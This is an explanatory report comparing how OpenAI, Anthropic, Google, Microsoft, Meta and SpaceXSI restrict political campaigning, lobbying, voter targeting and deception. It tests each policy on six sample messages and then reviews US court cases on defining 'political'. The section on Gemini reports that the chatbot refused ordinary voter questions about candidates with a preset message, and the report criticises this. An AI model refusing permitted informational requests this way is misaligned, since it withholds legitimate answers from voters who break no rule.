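In February 2023 OpenAI listed "political campaigning or lobbying" among its disallowed uses, along with malware and dating apps. Malfacini later called this ban "exceedingly broad" and said that the company had not wanted to "wade into those waters". In March 2023 OpenAI replaced it with a ban on a few uses it considered riskier, including high volumes of campaign material, messages aimed at particular groups of voters, and chatbots that represent a candidate. Political groups could still build a chatbot to encourage turnout. The current help page does not include this permission, and a party's turnout chatbot would now probably count as a forbidden campaign chatbot.

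Malfacini also explained that the narrower rule was hard to enforce because OpenAI did not want its detection tools to mistakenly block "product marketing materials for small businesses" or disease prevention campaigns. Mass mailings for shops and for candidates are hard for software to tell apart, and OpenAI had already decided that the ones for shops were helpful.

OpenAI first acted against a political campaign's use of its models in January 2024, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited money for independent political spending), had hired the start-up Delphi to build a chatbot that talked with voters online while imitating Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running for the Democratic presidential nomination. The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an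 AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). OpenAI still removed the developer's account, citing its rules against political campaigning and impersonation.

OpenAI removed the bot despite its disclaimer, so it was not only objecting to deception. But because the company gave two grounds, the case doesn't show whether it would have removed a bot that answered questions about Phillips's policies without speaking as him. The current page forbids both kinds of bot.

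In October 2025, OpenAI merged its separate rules for different products into one list, and its rule on political campaigning took its current form. The policy no longer mentioned targeting voter groups, but by June 2026 the help page covered it again, in more detail than before.

### Time to adapt

OpenAI has changed both the wording of the restriction and the reason it gives for it. In January 2024 it said it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", and that it would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying "until we know more". Experiments could in principle answer that question. In 2026 its stated aim is to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI" while people work out norms for its use in politics.

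This reason fits the structure of the rule fairly well. A temporary limit on volume and tailoring still allows the kind of campaigning voters are used to, including speeches that someone else wrote. A speech drafted with ChatGPT still takes a person an evening to deliver, but 5,000 letters that each make a different argument take almost no time or money to write, and voters are not used to them.

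This rationale fits less well with the details of the policy. Campaigns have sent everyone on a list the same email for decades, and OpenAI apparently forbids its models to write that too. The company doesn't explain on the help page why people need time to get used to tailored political messages but not tailored selling. It also names no date, event or finding that would end the restriction, so nobody outside the company can tell whether society has adapted enough.

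### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

Separate rules cover the advertisements that businesses pay to place in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), first published in March and last updated on 20 November, disallow advertisements of any scale that advocate for or against "political actors, elections, public policy, or contested social issues".

OpenAI's advertising policy is much broader than its campaigning rule. It rejects ads that advocate on taxes, climate policy or immigration enforcement, or that present a contested social issue as a matter of political debate. It also rejects ads that encourage people to vote, even if they don't favor a candidate. Government bodies cannot advertise at all, even to announce a public service. OpenAI also keeps ordinary ads out of conversations that involve political advocacy, so an ad for a kettle should not appear next to a user's draft of a campaign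 speech.

In its elections statement, OpenAI said its ban on political advertisements would apply "this cycle" and presented it as consistent with its rule against scaled campaign messaging. But the ban and the rule have different purposes. The ad policies are meant to protect users' trust and give advertisers suitable surroundings, which are ordinary commercial concerns for a company that sells advertising space. A newspaper could refuse political advertisements for the same reasons, without claiming that its readers needed time to adapt. The ban also continued after the midterm elections of 3 November; the update later that month still describes political advertisements as "currently disallowed".

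OpenAI can classify an advertisement more easily than a chatbot request because it sees the finished text, knows who is paying and can check the linked page. Automated systems, including language models, do most of the reviewing and pass some cases to people. Landing pages have to meet the same standards as advertisements, so an advertiser who links a harmless advertisement to a political appeal breaks the rules.

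Even so, the ad policies recreate the problem in the Swiss pig-farming case. A company can advertise gas boilers, but if a group urges people to stop buying them for the sake of the climate, its reason may count as policy advocacy. The group can still use newspapers, websites and other platforms, so the restriction harms it less than a ban from national television would. The harm would grow if people came to rely on ChatGPT for deciding what to buy.

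### The six messages

The heat-pump maker can have ChatGPT write any number of versions of "Order today" (Message 1), subject to the rules on spam, deceit and personal data. It could also advertise the pumps inside ChatGPT, because OpenAI accepts ads for household goods, as long as the company can support its claim that the pumps cut bills by a third. But OpenAI could reject the ad if it linked to a page asking readers to defend the tax credit.

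"Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2) isn't campaigning, since it concerns no candidate, party or ballot measure. It is lobbying under US tax law and in the ordinary sense of the word, so the most natural reading of the policy forbids even a single such message. If OpenAI meant "lobbying" to cover only professional contact with officials, the maker could send the message to a million people. Running it as an advertisement is clearly forbidden, because it takes a side on taxes and asks people to press a public official.

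OpenAI's usage policy allows the gas utility to write "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3) if the claim is honest. The utility might be able to run it as an advertisement too, but it would need evidence, because the ad policies prohibit unfounded comparisons with other companies. A reviewer who knew about the press criticism might also think the ad involves a public controversy.

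OpenAI also ordinarily permits the health charity's "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4). In the town about to vote on banning gas in new homes, mass emails with the same words could imply support for the ballot measure, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the place and date are enough to make them campaigning. If the charity ran the message as an advertisement, OpenAI's restrictions on health claims would apply. OpenAI may accept campaigns about disease from approved US advertisers if they contain no "policy advocacy", so a charity that explained on its website why the law should change might not qualify.

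Message 5 shows the effect of "direct or implied" most clearly. "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why" is not express advocacy, but five weeks before her election, readers could easily infer a case against her. The charity should therefore expect OpenAI to treat a mass email with these words as campaigning. A volunteer could still use them in a speech, but the charity could not run them as an advertisement in ChatGPT, even when no election is near.

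Message 6 breaks the usage policy under any reading, even if staff checked every email, because the campaign wants "Vote Marsh out" in 5,000 versions, each tailored to its reader. The campaign may still ask ChatGPT for slogans for its candidate to say aloud, and "Vote Marsh out" could be one of them.

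## How has Anthropic's rule on political content changed?

Anthropic now allows the personalised campaign emails that OpenAI forbids, as long as the sender deceives nobody and obeys the law. In June 2024 it had a general ban on campaign material, which covered even a single leaflet for a candidate. It lifted that ban in September 2025 but kept a narrower one on targeting individual voters, which it dropped in the policy in force since 12 November 2026. Most of the remaining restrictions are on deception, and several apply to businesses as well as campaigns.

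### From businesses to everyone

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, lists five versions of the policy since September 2023. The earliest, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), barred only businesses from using Claude for political advocacy, lobbying or targeted campaigns to influence elections and referendums. A political consultancy therefore could not use Claude to write a candidate's leaflet, though a volunteer could. The policy also barred everyone from generating misleading reviews, so Anthropic has restricted some commercial deception from the start.

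In the 6 June 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic extended the political ban to all users. Nobody was allowed to use Claude to promote a "candidate, party, issue or position", or to ask for votes, donations or public support for a political entity. Anthropic also banned lobbying and, unlike OpenAI, defined it. Lobbying meant trying to influence officials, legislators or regulators on laws, regulations or policies, by writing to them or running campaigns to sway public opinion.

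This definition was broader than the main American legal ones. The tax rule for charities leaves out regulations, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act leaves out appeals to the public, but Anthropic's definition covered both. It also set no minimum, so a citizen who had Claude draft one letter asking a senator to oppose a bill broke the rule.

The words "issue or position" made the rule broader still. A student who asked Claude for a persuasive essay on lowering the voting age was asking it to advocate a political position. Anthropic surely did not want to stop the student, but the wording did not distinguish a class essay from a million leaflets.

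Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before the presidential election, described the revision as clarifying which uses were prohibited. In a later review of its election work, Anthropic wrote that it had "expanded" its policies to address influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference. "Expanded" is more accurate, because the 2024 text extended to individuals a ban that had previously covered only businesses.

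### The end of the general ban

When Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it was lifting the broad ban, it said it had thought the ban appropriate because of the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content to democratic processes. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024, when it said it would not allow campaigning applications until it knew more.

Anthropic changed the rule in 2025 because users had complained that the ban blocked legitimate work. It did not claim that it now understood the risks or that they had gone away. That is a good reason to drop a rule that covered a student's essay. But the ban blocked legitimate work just as much in 2024, so the complaints are better evidence that the original ban was too broad than that circumstances had changed.

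From September 2025, Anthropic allowed people to use Claude to argue for a candidate or a law, and to lobby if their material contained no demonstrably false claims. It still banned deceptive political movements, voter suppression, and automated mass messages that hid their artificial origin from voters or officials.

It also forbade "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A message tailored to its reader can be honest, so Anthropic needed a reason other than deception to ban targeting. Its announcement described the activity it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive", and "invasive" suggests that the objection to targeting was about privacy. The company had been concerned about targeting for some time. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* lists voter profiling and targeting among the tactics that Anthropic tested its models against.

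The privacy objection does not explain why the ban covered only politics. A retailer that tailors an offer to a customer may use equally personal information, yet Anthropic had no matching ban on personalised selling. Political opinions are unusually sensitive, but so are the health problems and debts that a company might use to choose its customers. For fourteen months, targeting was the clearest case in which Anthropic treated political campaigns more strictly than businesses.

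The 2025 text also barred "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", which was hard to apply because every campaign asks for votes systematically. When Anthropic summarised its election rules in April 2026, it listed deceptive campaigns, fake content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading voting information, but left out the ban on targeting, which was still in force.

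### Why Anthropic dropped the targeting ban

When Anthropic published the current version in October 2026, it explained that the targeting ban had blocked lawful uses, such as voter information in several languages and election officials telling voters that a ballot needs correcting. If a voter forgets to sign the envelope of a postal ballot, for example, the election office has to look up the voter's record and write to that person about the mistake. Read literally, the old rule prohibited this because the office uses individual data to personalise a message about voting.

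These examples are convincing, but they justify only an exception for election officials and neutral information. Anthropic instead removed the whole clause, so campaigns may now also use Claude to work out which arguments will persuade which voters. One argument for removing it entirely is that an exception would be hard to enforce. A group could send a neutral voting reminder only to neighbourhoods that favour its candidate, and the text would not reveal the purpose. Still, the trouble election officials had with the rule is not evidence that targeting by campaigns is harmless.

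Political uses now fall under the same privacy rules as all other uses. Anthropic forbids users to break privacy laws, misuse private information such as health data, or infer people's political opinions from biometric data such as their faces. A campaign that guesses opinions from magazine subscriptions breaks none of these rules unless the law where it operates forbids this.

Journalists described the revision in nearly opposite ways. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo emphasised that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Anthropic specified more kinds of deception but relaxed the rules for honest campaigns. The new text took effect nine days after the 3 November midterms, too late to affect them.

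The main changes for political users across the three versions are these:

| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a candidate or political position | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lobbying | Forbidden | Allowed without false claims | Allowed without false claims or hidden sponsors |
| Fitting campaign messages to individuals | Forbidden, as campaigning | Forbidden | Allowed where lawful |
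| Automated mass messages to voters | Forbidden, as campaigning | Forbidden if they hide their artificial origin | Forbidden if they hide their artificial origin |
| When Anthropic may act against an account | When it learns of a violation | When it learns of a violation | When it suspects a violation |

Rijo also points out that Anthropic removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses. Previously, a news site that used Claude to automatically generate and publish election reports had to disclose its use of AI and have a qualified person review the reports. The rules on false information still apply to such a site.

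### Deceptive campaigns

Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns covers both political and commercial activity. It first bans fake people, accounts, news outlets and organisations that mislead the public about who is speaking or how many people agree. It names fake reviews, sockpuppets (invented identities that one person controls) and astroturfing (disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support). Anthropic had already banned fake reviews in 2023 and 2024, so this part mostly reorganises existing rules.

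Users also may not misrepresent or intentionally conceal who is sponsoring a message meant to influence the public, officials or "other decision-makers". This addresses a problem that the US express advocacy test created. The two brothers who called themselves Republicans for Clean Air could advertise without disclosing who they were, because their advertisements avoided explicit words about voting. Under Anthropic's rule, neither the wording of the advertisements nor the medium would matter. But the rule doesn't require a label, so it isn't clear whether a sponsor who merely leaves its name off a leaflet has broken it.

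Anthropic also forbids distributing content through websites or accounts that falsely appear independent of one another. For example, a gas utility could not run twenty local news sites that all praised its pipes. A related ban covers planting such material in sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers. Otherwise, a chatbot's answer about pipe safety might rely on twenty sites that the utility controlled. The prohibition extends to building or selling tools for such a campaign, so a marketing agency can break it without running one.

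The policy treats these methods the same way whether the subject is political or commercial. Users may not promote a product or a politician through fake accounts, but they may promote either in an openly signed email. Anthropic reached this position mainly by relaxing its political rules, since it had never generally banned honest advertising. A rule against deception may still affect politics and commerce unequally, because one may rely on hidden sponsors more than the other.

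### What is left of the commercial and political line

Anthropic still has a separate section on elections, called "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". Some of it repeats general rules in a political setting, such as the rule against impersonating real people, which also covers candidates. Other parts treat politics differently from other subjects.

The clearest example is the ban on false or misleading information in "political and electoral contexts", including claims about candidates, parties, policies and voting. Anthropic doesn't define "political", so someone still has to decide which messages the clause covers. This often makes little difference, because other sections forbid misleading information about people, organisations, laws, health and science in any context. It matters more for claims about the effects of a policy, such as "This tax will cost every family $2,000". That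 is a forecast, and supporters and opponents of the tax will disagree about whether it is misleading.

The clause also makes no allowance for honest mistakes, which US courts give to political speakers but not to advertisers. It holds a campaign volunteer to much the same standard as a company, although the volunteer may have no way to check what a senator did in a closed committee meeting.

The rule on automated messages may also be stricter for politics. Anthropic forbids mass automated calls and messages to voters or officials if they "conceal their artificial origin". A business has to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't have to label a mass email that Claude wrote. If leaving the label off a political email counts as concealment, campaigns have a duty that businesses do not. "Conceal" more naturally means taking an active step, such as signing the email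 with an invented volunteer's name. However, Anthropic's ban on concealing sponsors covers only intentional concealment, and this rule does not include the word "intentionally", so it may be broader. In 2024, Anthropic forbade all users to present Claude's output as human-generated. That rule applied to campaigns and businesses alike and, read literally, would have stopped a shopkeeper from signing a newsletter that Claude wrote.

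Anthropic dropped its own ban on political targeting, but it forbids any use that breaks the law, so what its users may do also depends on where they are. An EU political campaign that sends tailored online advertisements without the explicit consent that European law requires also breaks Anthropic's policy, while a company advertising kettles there has to follow only the general privacy rules. The same political use of Claude can therefore be allowed in Ohio and forbidden in Bavaria.

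### From learning to suspecting

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic could limit or end a user's access if it learned that the user had violated the policy. It may now act if it suspects a violation. Rijo notes that the company also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. Anthropic had included warnings in 2023 but later removed them.

The lower threshold suits the new kind of rule. Under the 2024 ban, asking for a leaflet supporting a candidate was itself a violation, visible to anyone reading the conversation. But a request for ten product reviews could come from a company preparing fake ones or a teacher preparing an exercise. Anthropic can rarely see where the text ends up, so if it had to be certain before acting, it would seldom enforce the rules on deception.

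Honest users are at risk because ordinary work can resemble deception. A public relations firm might draft opinion articles for six clients who really do agree with each other, and to Anthropic this could look like one sponsor posing as six. Under the old wording, the firm could reply that it had done nothing wrong, so Anthropic could not have learned of a violation. Now Anthropic needs only a suspicion, and the policy does not define how strong that suspicion must be. The firm's risk no longer depends on whether its articles are political but on whether they look coordinated.

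### The six messages

All three versions of the rule allow the heat-pump maker's "Order today" (Message 1), in as many variations as the maker likes, if the claim about heating bills is true and the mailing isn't spam.

"Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2) broke the 2024 rules in two ways, because it promoted a political position and was lobbying as Anthropic defined it. Since September 2025 the heat-pump maker has been free to send it. Under the current text, the maker still may not hide its role by sending the appeal from an invented homeowners' association, or have Claude flood the senator's office with automated letters made to look as if individual constituents wrote them.

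The gas utility's claim "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3) was probably acceptable under every version of the rule, provided it was accurate. This was less certain in 2024, because the utility was answering press criticism and a reviewer might have considered pipe safety a political issue. Whether it is a political issue no longer matters much, because the policy forbids misleading information about a company in any context.

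In 2024, Anthropic's rule forbade the health charity's "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4), at least as part of a campaign against gas heating, because it advocated a position on a public question. The charity may now use the message if the medical evidence supports it, even in the town about to vote on banning gas in new homes. If the heat-pump maker secretly paid for the message, Anthropic's sponsorship rule would forbid it, even though a US court might still give the charity full protection.

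Anthropic's 2024 rule also forbade message 5, "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why", because it promoted a position on heating and pressed an official about it. In 2025 the charity could send it to all its members but could not use profiles of individual voters to choose recipients. It may now use such profiles, subject to the law. Accuracy remains a difficulty. If Marsh had voted for a large budget bill with one clause on gas heating, her supporters could reasonably call the message misleading, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it would settle such a dispute.

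Message 6 is "Vote Marsh out" in 5,000 versions, each fitted to its reader. The 2024 rule forbade it because it asked for votes, and the 2025 rule forbade it as personalised targeting, though in 2025 the campaign could probably have sent one version to everybody. The campaign may now send all 5,000 if it doesn't hide who is behind them or that they are automated, and if it complies with election and privacy law. The claims in every version must also be accurate, and checking them is considerable work if Claude has written a different argument for each reader. A cautious campaign would check them all and disclose in the email that AI wrote it.

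## What do other AI developers forbid?

The usage policies of Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok) have no general ban on campaign messages like the one in OpenAI's policy. Neither does Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models. These companies mainly forbid deception, and most of their rules apply to businesses and candidates alike. But Google and Meta also sell advertising space, and they treat far more content as political when it runs as a paid ad.

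### Rules against deception

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) bars "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" if the user makes them "in order to deceive". A volunteer who puts the wrong polling date on a leaflet breaks this rule only if they do it on purpose. Anthropic's rule on political misinformation has no exception for mistakes. Google's rule may not cover a lie about a candidate's private life, which is not obviously a claim about a democratic process, but its separate ban on "other deceptive actions" might. Google's policy does not mention campaigning or lobbying.

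Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that people can download and run themselves. It forbids users to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", and gives disinformation, spam, impersonation and fake reviews as examples. It has no rule about candidates, elections or lobbying. Meta's separate *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page defines disinformation as false or misleadingly presented information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". The words "or does" include unintentional deception, but the policy itself seems to require intent. So a campaign that misreads a senator's voting record in good faith can't be sure whether it has broken the rule.

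Meta forbids users to represent Llama's output as human-generated, without exception. Google forbids people to claim, with intent to deceive, that a text was created "solely by a human". A volunteer who edits a Gemini draft and signs it probably complies with Google's policy, but it is less clear that doing the same with a Llama draft complies with Meta's.

### Microsoft and politicians' voices

In version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, dated 1 April 2025, Microsoft forbids customers to imitate a politician's or government official's voice or appearance, "even with their consent". Other people can consent to being imitated. The owner of a heat-pump company could have a model read an advertisement in her own voice, but a senator could not have one deliver a speech in Spanish in his own voice. Microsoft doesn't define "politician", so a first-time candidate for a school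 board may not know whether the ban applies.

Microsoft welcomes campaigns as users. Its *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI* offers them free training and promises to ensure that they "have the tools to succeed". Microsoft's code prohibits intentionally deceptive content that is likely to harm the public interest, including false advertising and untrue content about "election integrity, or civic participation". Customers also may not infer people's race or religion, or other sensitive information without explicit consent. This rule limits retailers as well as campaigns.

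Microsoft's code has no rule about lobbying or issue advocacy, but Microsoft could still prohibit them. The code forbids any use that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which is broad enough to cover almost any campaign Microsoft objects to.

Microsoft applies the code to the models it hosts as Azure OpenAI Service. The code has no equivalent of OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, so the rules for a campaign email may depend on which company supplies the model.

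### Leaving politics to local law

SpaceXSI (2026) relies mostly on the law to limit political uses. Its policy, in effect since 14 August, requires users to "comply with the law" and bars content that is "illegal or prohibited under the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction". It contains nothing specific about elections, lobbying or targeting. Users may not create fake accounts, falsify endorsements, deceptively impersonate real people or portray someone "in a false light", which could cover a fabricated scene in an attack advertisement.

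This approach leaves governments, including those that punish criticism, to decide what counts as political, so the company doesn't have to. Where the law forbids insulting the president, a leaflet that does so also breaks SpaceXSI's policy. Google and Meta also prohibit unlawful uses, so their users face the same problem.

Some developers release models without a use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists several, including one under Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen licence. Most of the others had standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

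The table compares the policies and includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's for reference. "Not mentioned" means a policy has no specific rule on the subject, though its general rules still apply.

| Developer | Date of text | Campaign content | Issue advocacy | Lobbying | Targeting | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Forbidden at scale | Not mentioned | Forbidden, undefined | Forbidden in campaigns | Forbidden |
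| Anthropic | November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without false claims or hidden sponsors | Allowed where lawful | Forbidden, with extra election rules |
| Google | December 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; personal data needs any consent the law requires | Forbidden if intended |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Only politicians' voices and images forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No political rule; limits on inferring sensitive traits | Forbidden, including on elections |
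| Meta (Llama 4) | Undated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No political rule; limits on sensitive data | Forbidden |
| SpaceXSI | August 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; general privacy rule | Forbidden |

### What Gemini will say about elections

A developer can also restrict political content by having its assistant decline to answer. Field reports in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that in March 2024 Google began limiting what Gemini would say about elections "out of an abundance of caution". TechCrunch reported that Gemini responded to questions about parties, candidates or politicians with a preset message.

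Unlike a ban on campaigning, this kind of limit denies answers to users who break no rule by asking about a candidate, many of them voters looking for information. A question about a candidate's age gets the same refusal as a request for an attack advertisement. Analytics Insight quoted a refusal in which Google's Gemini suggested using Google Search instead.

Google seems to have relaxed the limit since then, though the evidence is thin. That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026) describes a June conversation in which the blogger asked Gemini which person was the biggest threat to world peace. Gemini named a political leader only after the blogger pressed it. The 2024 restriction would probably have blocked that answer, but one conversation can't establish how Gemini treats candidates in general. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Google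 announced additional protections against misleading election images.

### Why a licence cannot monitor

When customers use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can check what they ask for. Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that automated systems scan requests sent through the Gemini API, the interface businesses use to build on the model, and that staff look into suspicious projects. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Meta states in its FAQ that after a download it "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them.

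Meta can still set limits through the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which requires users to obey the law and follow its use policy. If Meta learned of a violation, it could presumably end the licence or sue, but someone else would usually have to notice first. The Llama 4 policy gives an email address for reporting violations. But a senator's office that suspects a thousand letters from citizens are fake may not know which developer to tell, because the letters would look the same whichever model wrote them.

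A licence may also bind some users more than others. xAI's licence for Grok 2, an older downloadable model, permits commercial use only if it follows the company's usage policy, but the same clause doesn't attach that condition to noncommercial use. Under that wording, a consultancy working for a campaign has to follow the policy, while an unpaid volunteer might not have to.

Meta has since released a model under a licence that sets no limits on use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model, which runs locally and came out in August under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses". The new licence is simpler for programmers, but it also means that Meta has not asked Glimmer's users to avoid fake reviews or disinformation, although the law still applies to them.

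Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a more powerful model, which followed in October under a separate licence. Meta says the model can run on two high-end desktop computers. It also gave the model extra safety training, whose effects are built into the weights people download, unlike a monitoring system. But Meta lets developers train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. Safety training also mostly targets severe dangers, not tasks like writing a polite letter asking for a vote.

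A political consultancy that OpenAI turns away can run an open-weight model on its own computers and write 5,000 tailored letters without any AI developer seeing them. A volunteer without the equipment or technical skill is more likely to use a hosted chatbot and be subject to its rules. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company falls between the two, because the host can monitor requests on its servers and, Meta warns, may add its own terms.

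### Two definitions of "political"

Meta sets no rule about political subjects for Llama users, but it has a broad one for advertisers. *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers ads by or about candidates and political figures, ads about any election or ballot initiative (even neutral reminders to vote), and ads about "any social issue". Advertisers in designated countries must get Meta's authorisation to run these ads and show who paid for them. They must also disclose realistic images, video or audio made with outside AI tools that show invented people or events, or real people doing things they never did. Meta refuses almost all of these ads in the EU.

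Google uses a narrower definition for advertisers. Its *Political content* policy defines a US election ad as one that features a federal or state officeholder or candidate, a party, or a statewide ballot measure. The ad doesn't have to mention an election or take a side, and the definition has no time window like the 60 days in US broadcasting law. Google verifies these advertisers and restricts their targeting. The definition excludes ads about climate change that name no politician and ads about a town's ballot measure.

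In India, Google also counts any ad that features a member of parliament as an election ad, even if a company is only using the politician to sell something. Google doesn't require such a company to get the certificate that India's election commission issues for political ads, but the company must still be verified.

Google's ad rules separate political from commercial speech more sharply than its AI usage policy does. The usage policy lets a campaign have Gemini write a different appeal for each reader, but a campaign that buys Google ads can't target its audience as freely as commercial advertisers can.

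There are practical reasons for the difference. Advertisements are easier to classify than chatbot requests, many countries impose legal duties on companies that run political ads, and a label is a milder restriction than a ban. But in 2023 Meta went beyond labels and barred campaigns, along with advertisers in other regulated industries, from using its own AI tools for making ads (Paul, 2023, *Meta bars political campaigns from using its gen AI ad tools*). Under the Llama 4 policy, though, a campaign may write the same ad with a downloaded model and then buy space for it from Meta.

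### The six messages

Meta's two sets of rules produce the sharpest contrast, here for messages that run in the United States.

The heat-pump maker can use Llama 4 to write "Order today" (Message 1) and run it as an ordinary ad, as long as the ad's claim about heating bills is true.

The Llama policy also allows "Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2), because it doesn't restrict lobbying. If the maker ran it as an ad, it would very likely count as social issue advertising, so the maker would need authorisation and a "Paid for by" label.

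The gas utility may use Llama to write "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3) if it can support the claim. Meta's definition of disinformation includes facts presented to suggest a false conclusion, so the utility shouldn't rely on a single favourable statistic. The ad needs a label if Meta's reviewers see pipe safety as a social issue rather than just a company's boast, and the press criticism makes that more likely.

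Llama's users may write "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4) if the evidence supports it. Meta treats health as a social issue, so the charity would probably need a label for the ad anywhere in the country. In the town about to vote on banning gas in new homes, the ballot measure would be a second reason to label it. Google's definition of an election ad leaves out local measures, so the ad would not count as one in that town.

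The Llama policy allows Message 5, "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why", if it is accurate. If the charity runs it as an ad, Meta requires a label and Google requires verification, however far away the election is, because the ad is about a serving senator. If Marsh sat in Washington's state senate instead of the US Senate, Meta would not let the charity run the ad in that state.

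The campaign may use Llama 4 to write 5,000 versions of "Vote Marsh out" (Message 6), provided it has a legal right to the personal data and doesn't pass the letters off as human work. Meta can't see whether the campaign meets either condition. If the campaign buys Facebook ads instead, Meta will check the campaign's identity and show the public who paid.

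## Can anyone apply the word "political" consistently?

People mostly agree that a message is political if it names a candidate or asks for a vote, but they agree much less about messages on public issues such as health, housing or the treatment of animals. US courts have faced this problem since the 1970s, in disputes over bus advertising, street signs and clothing at polling places. Researchers have measured it on Facebook since 2018. An AI developer that restricts political content has to make similar judgments, usually with less information than a bus company or an advertising platform has.

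### A candidate's card in Shaker Heights

In 1970 Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature, tried to buy advertising space on Shaker Heights' city-run transit system. His advertisement described him as old-fashioned about honesty, integrity and good government. Space was available, but the city's contract with its advertising agent barred political advertising. The city accepted advertisements from cigarette and liquor companies, banks, shops and churches.

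In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court sided with the city by five votes to four. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the five, gave practical reasons. Short campaign advertisements might put long-term commercial income at risk, passengers could not avoid the messages, and the city might appear to favour some politicians if it had to divide limited space among them. Justice William Brennan, writing for the dissenters, thought that a city that sold space to the public could not reject advertisements because of their subject.

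Lehman's ad promoted a candidate by name, so the justices never had to decide where political advertising begins. Transit agencies later relied on the ruling to refuse messages that were much harder to classify.

### Signs in Gilbert, Arizona

The town of Gilbert set different limits on outdoor signs depending on their subject. A resident could put up an "ideological" sign of up to 20 square feet and leave it up indefinitely. An election sign could be larger in some places but had to come down soon after the vote. A sign directing people to an event could be no larger than six square feet and could stay up only from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. Good News Community Church, which had no building of its own, put up signs every weekend to tell people where it was meeting, and the town cited it for breaking the time limit.

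All nine justices agreed in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that the town had violated the First Amendment. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six of them, held that strict scrutiny applies to any rule that depends on what a sign says, even if the town meant no harm. He gave the example of three signs that Gilbert would have treated differently: one announcing a book club on the philosopher John Locke, one asking people to vote for a follower of Locke, and one expressing Locke's ideas.

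A rule can be easy to apply consistently and still have no good reason behind it. Gilbert's inspectors could probably have told those signs apart, but the town lost because it could not justify treating them differently. It said it wanted attractive, safe streets, but a sign pointing to a church service is no uglier than an ideological one and is probably less distracting to drivers.

In 2022 the Court limited *Reed*, holding that Austin, Texas, could apply different rules to billboards that advertise something located elsewhere. An inspector has to read a billboard to know which rules apply, but can then check where the advertised thing is.

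### Clothing at polling places

Courts are less strict about speech rules in places the government runs for a particular purpose, such as buses or polling places. The government may exclude whole subjects there if the rule is reasonable and doesn't favour one side. Minnesota's rule failed even this milder test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018).

The state did not let people wear political badges, buttons or other insignia when they came to vote. Before the 2010 election, it gave election officials a list of things to exclude:

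1. items with the name of a political party
2. items with the name of a candidate
3. items supporting or opposing a ballot question
4. "issue oriented material designed to influence or impact voting"
5. material promoting a group with "recognizable political views"

Andrew Cilek came to vote wearing a "Don't Tread on Me" T-shirt with a Tea Party Patriots logo and a "Please I. D. Me" button, and said that officials turned him away.

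Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, accepted that a state may keep campaigning out of a polling place and thought the first three categories were clear. He found the fourth unclear because Minnesota defined an "issue" as any subject on which a candidate or party on the ballot had taken a stance, so an official would need a "mental index" of every platform. He thought the fifth was worse, because many organisations take positions on public questions, including the AARP, which represents older Americans, and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. At the hearing, the state's lawyer said officials would admit a T-shirt printed with the First Amendment but might exclude one printed with the Second, which protects the right to bear arms.

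Roberts also worried that officials' own politics would influence what they noticed. A ban meant to keep polling places calm would then have the opposite effect, because voters would see officials enforcing it unfairly.

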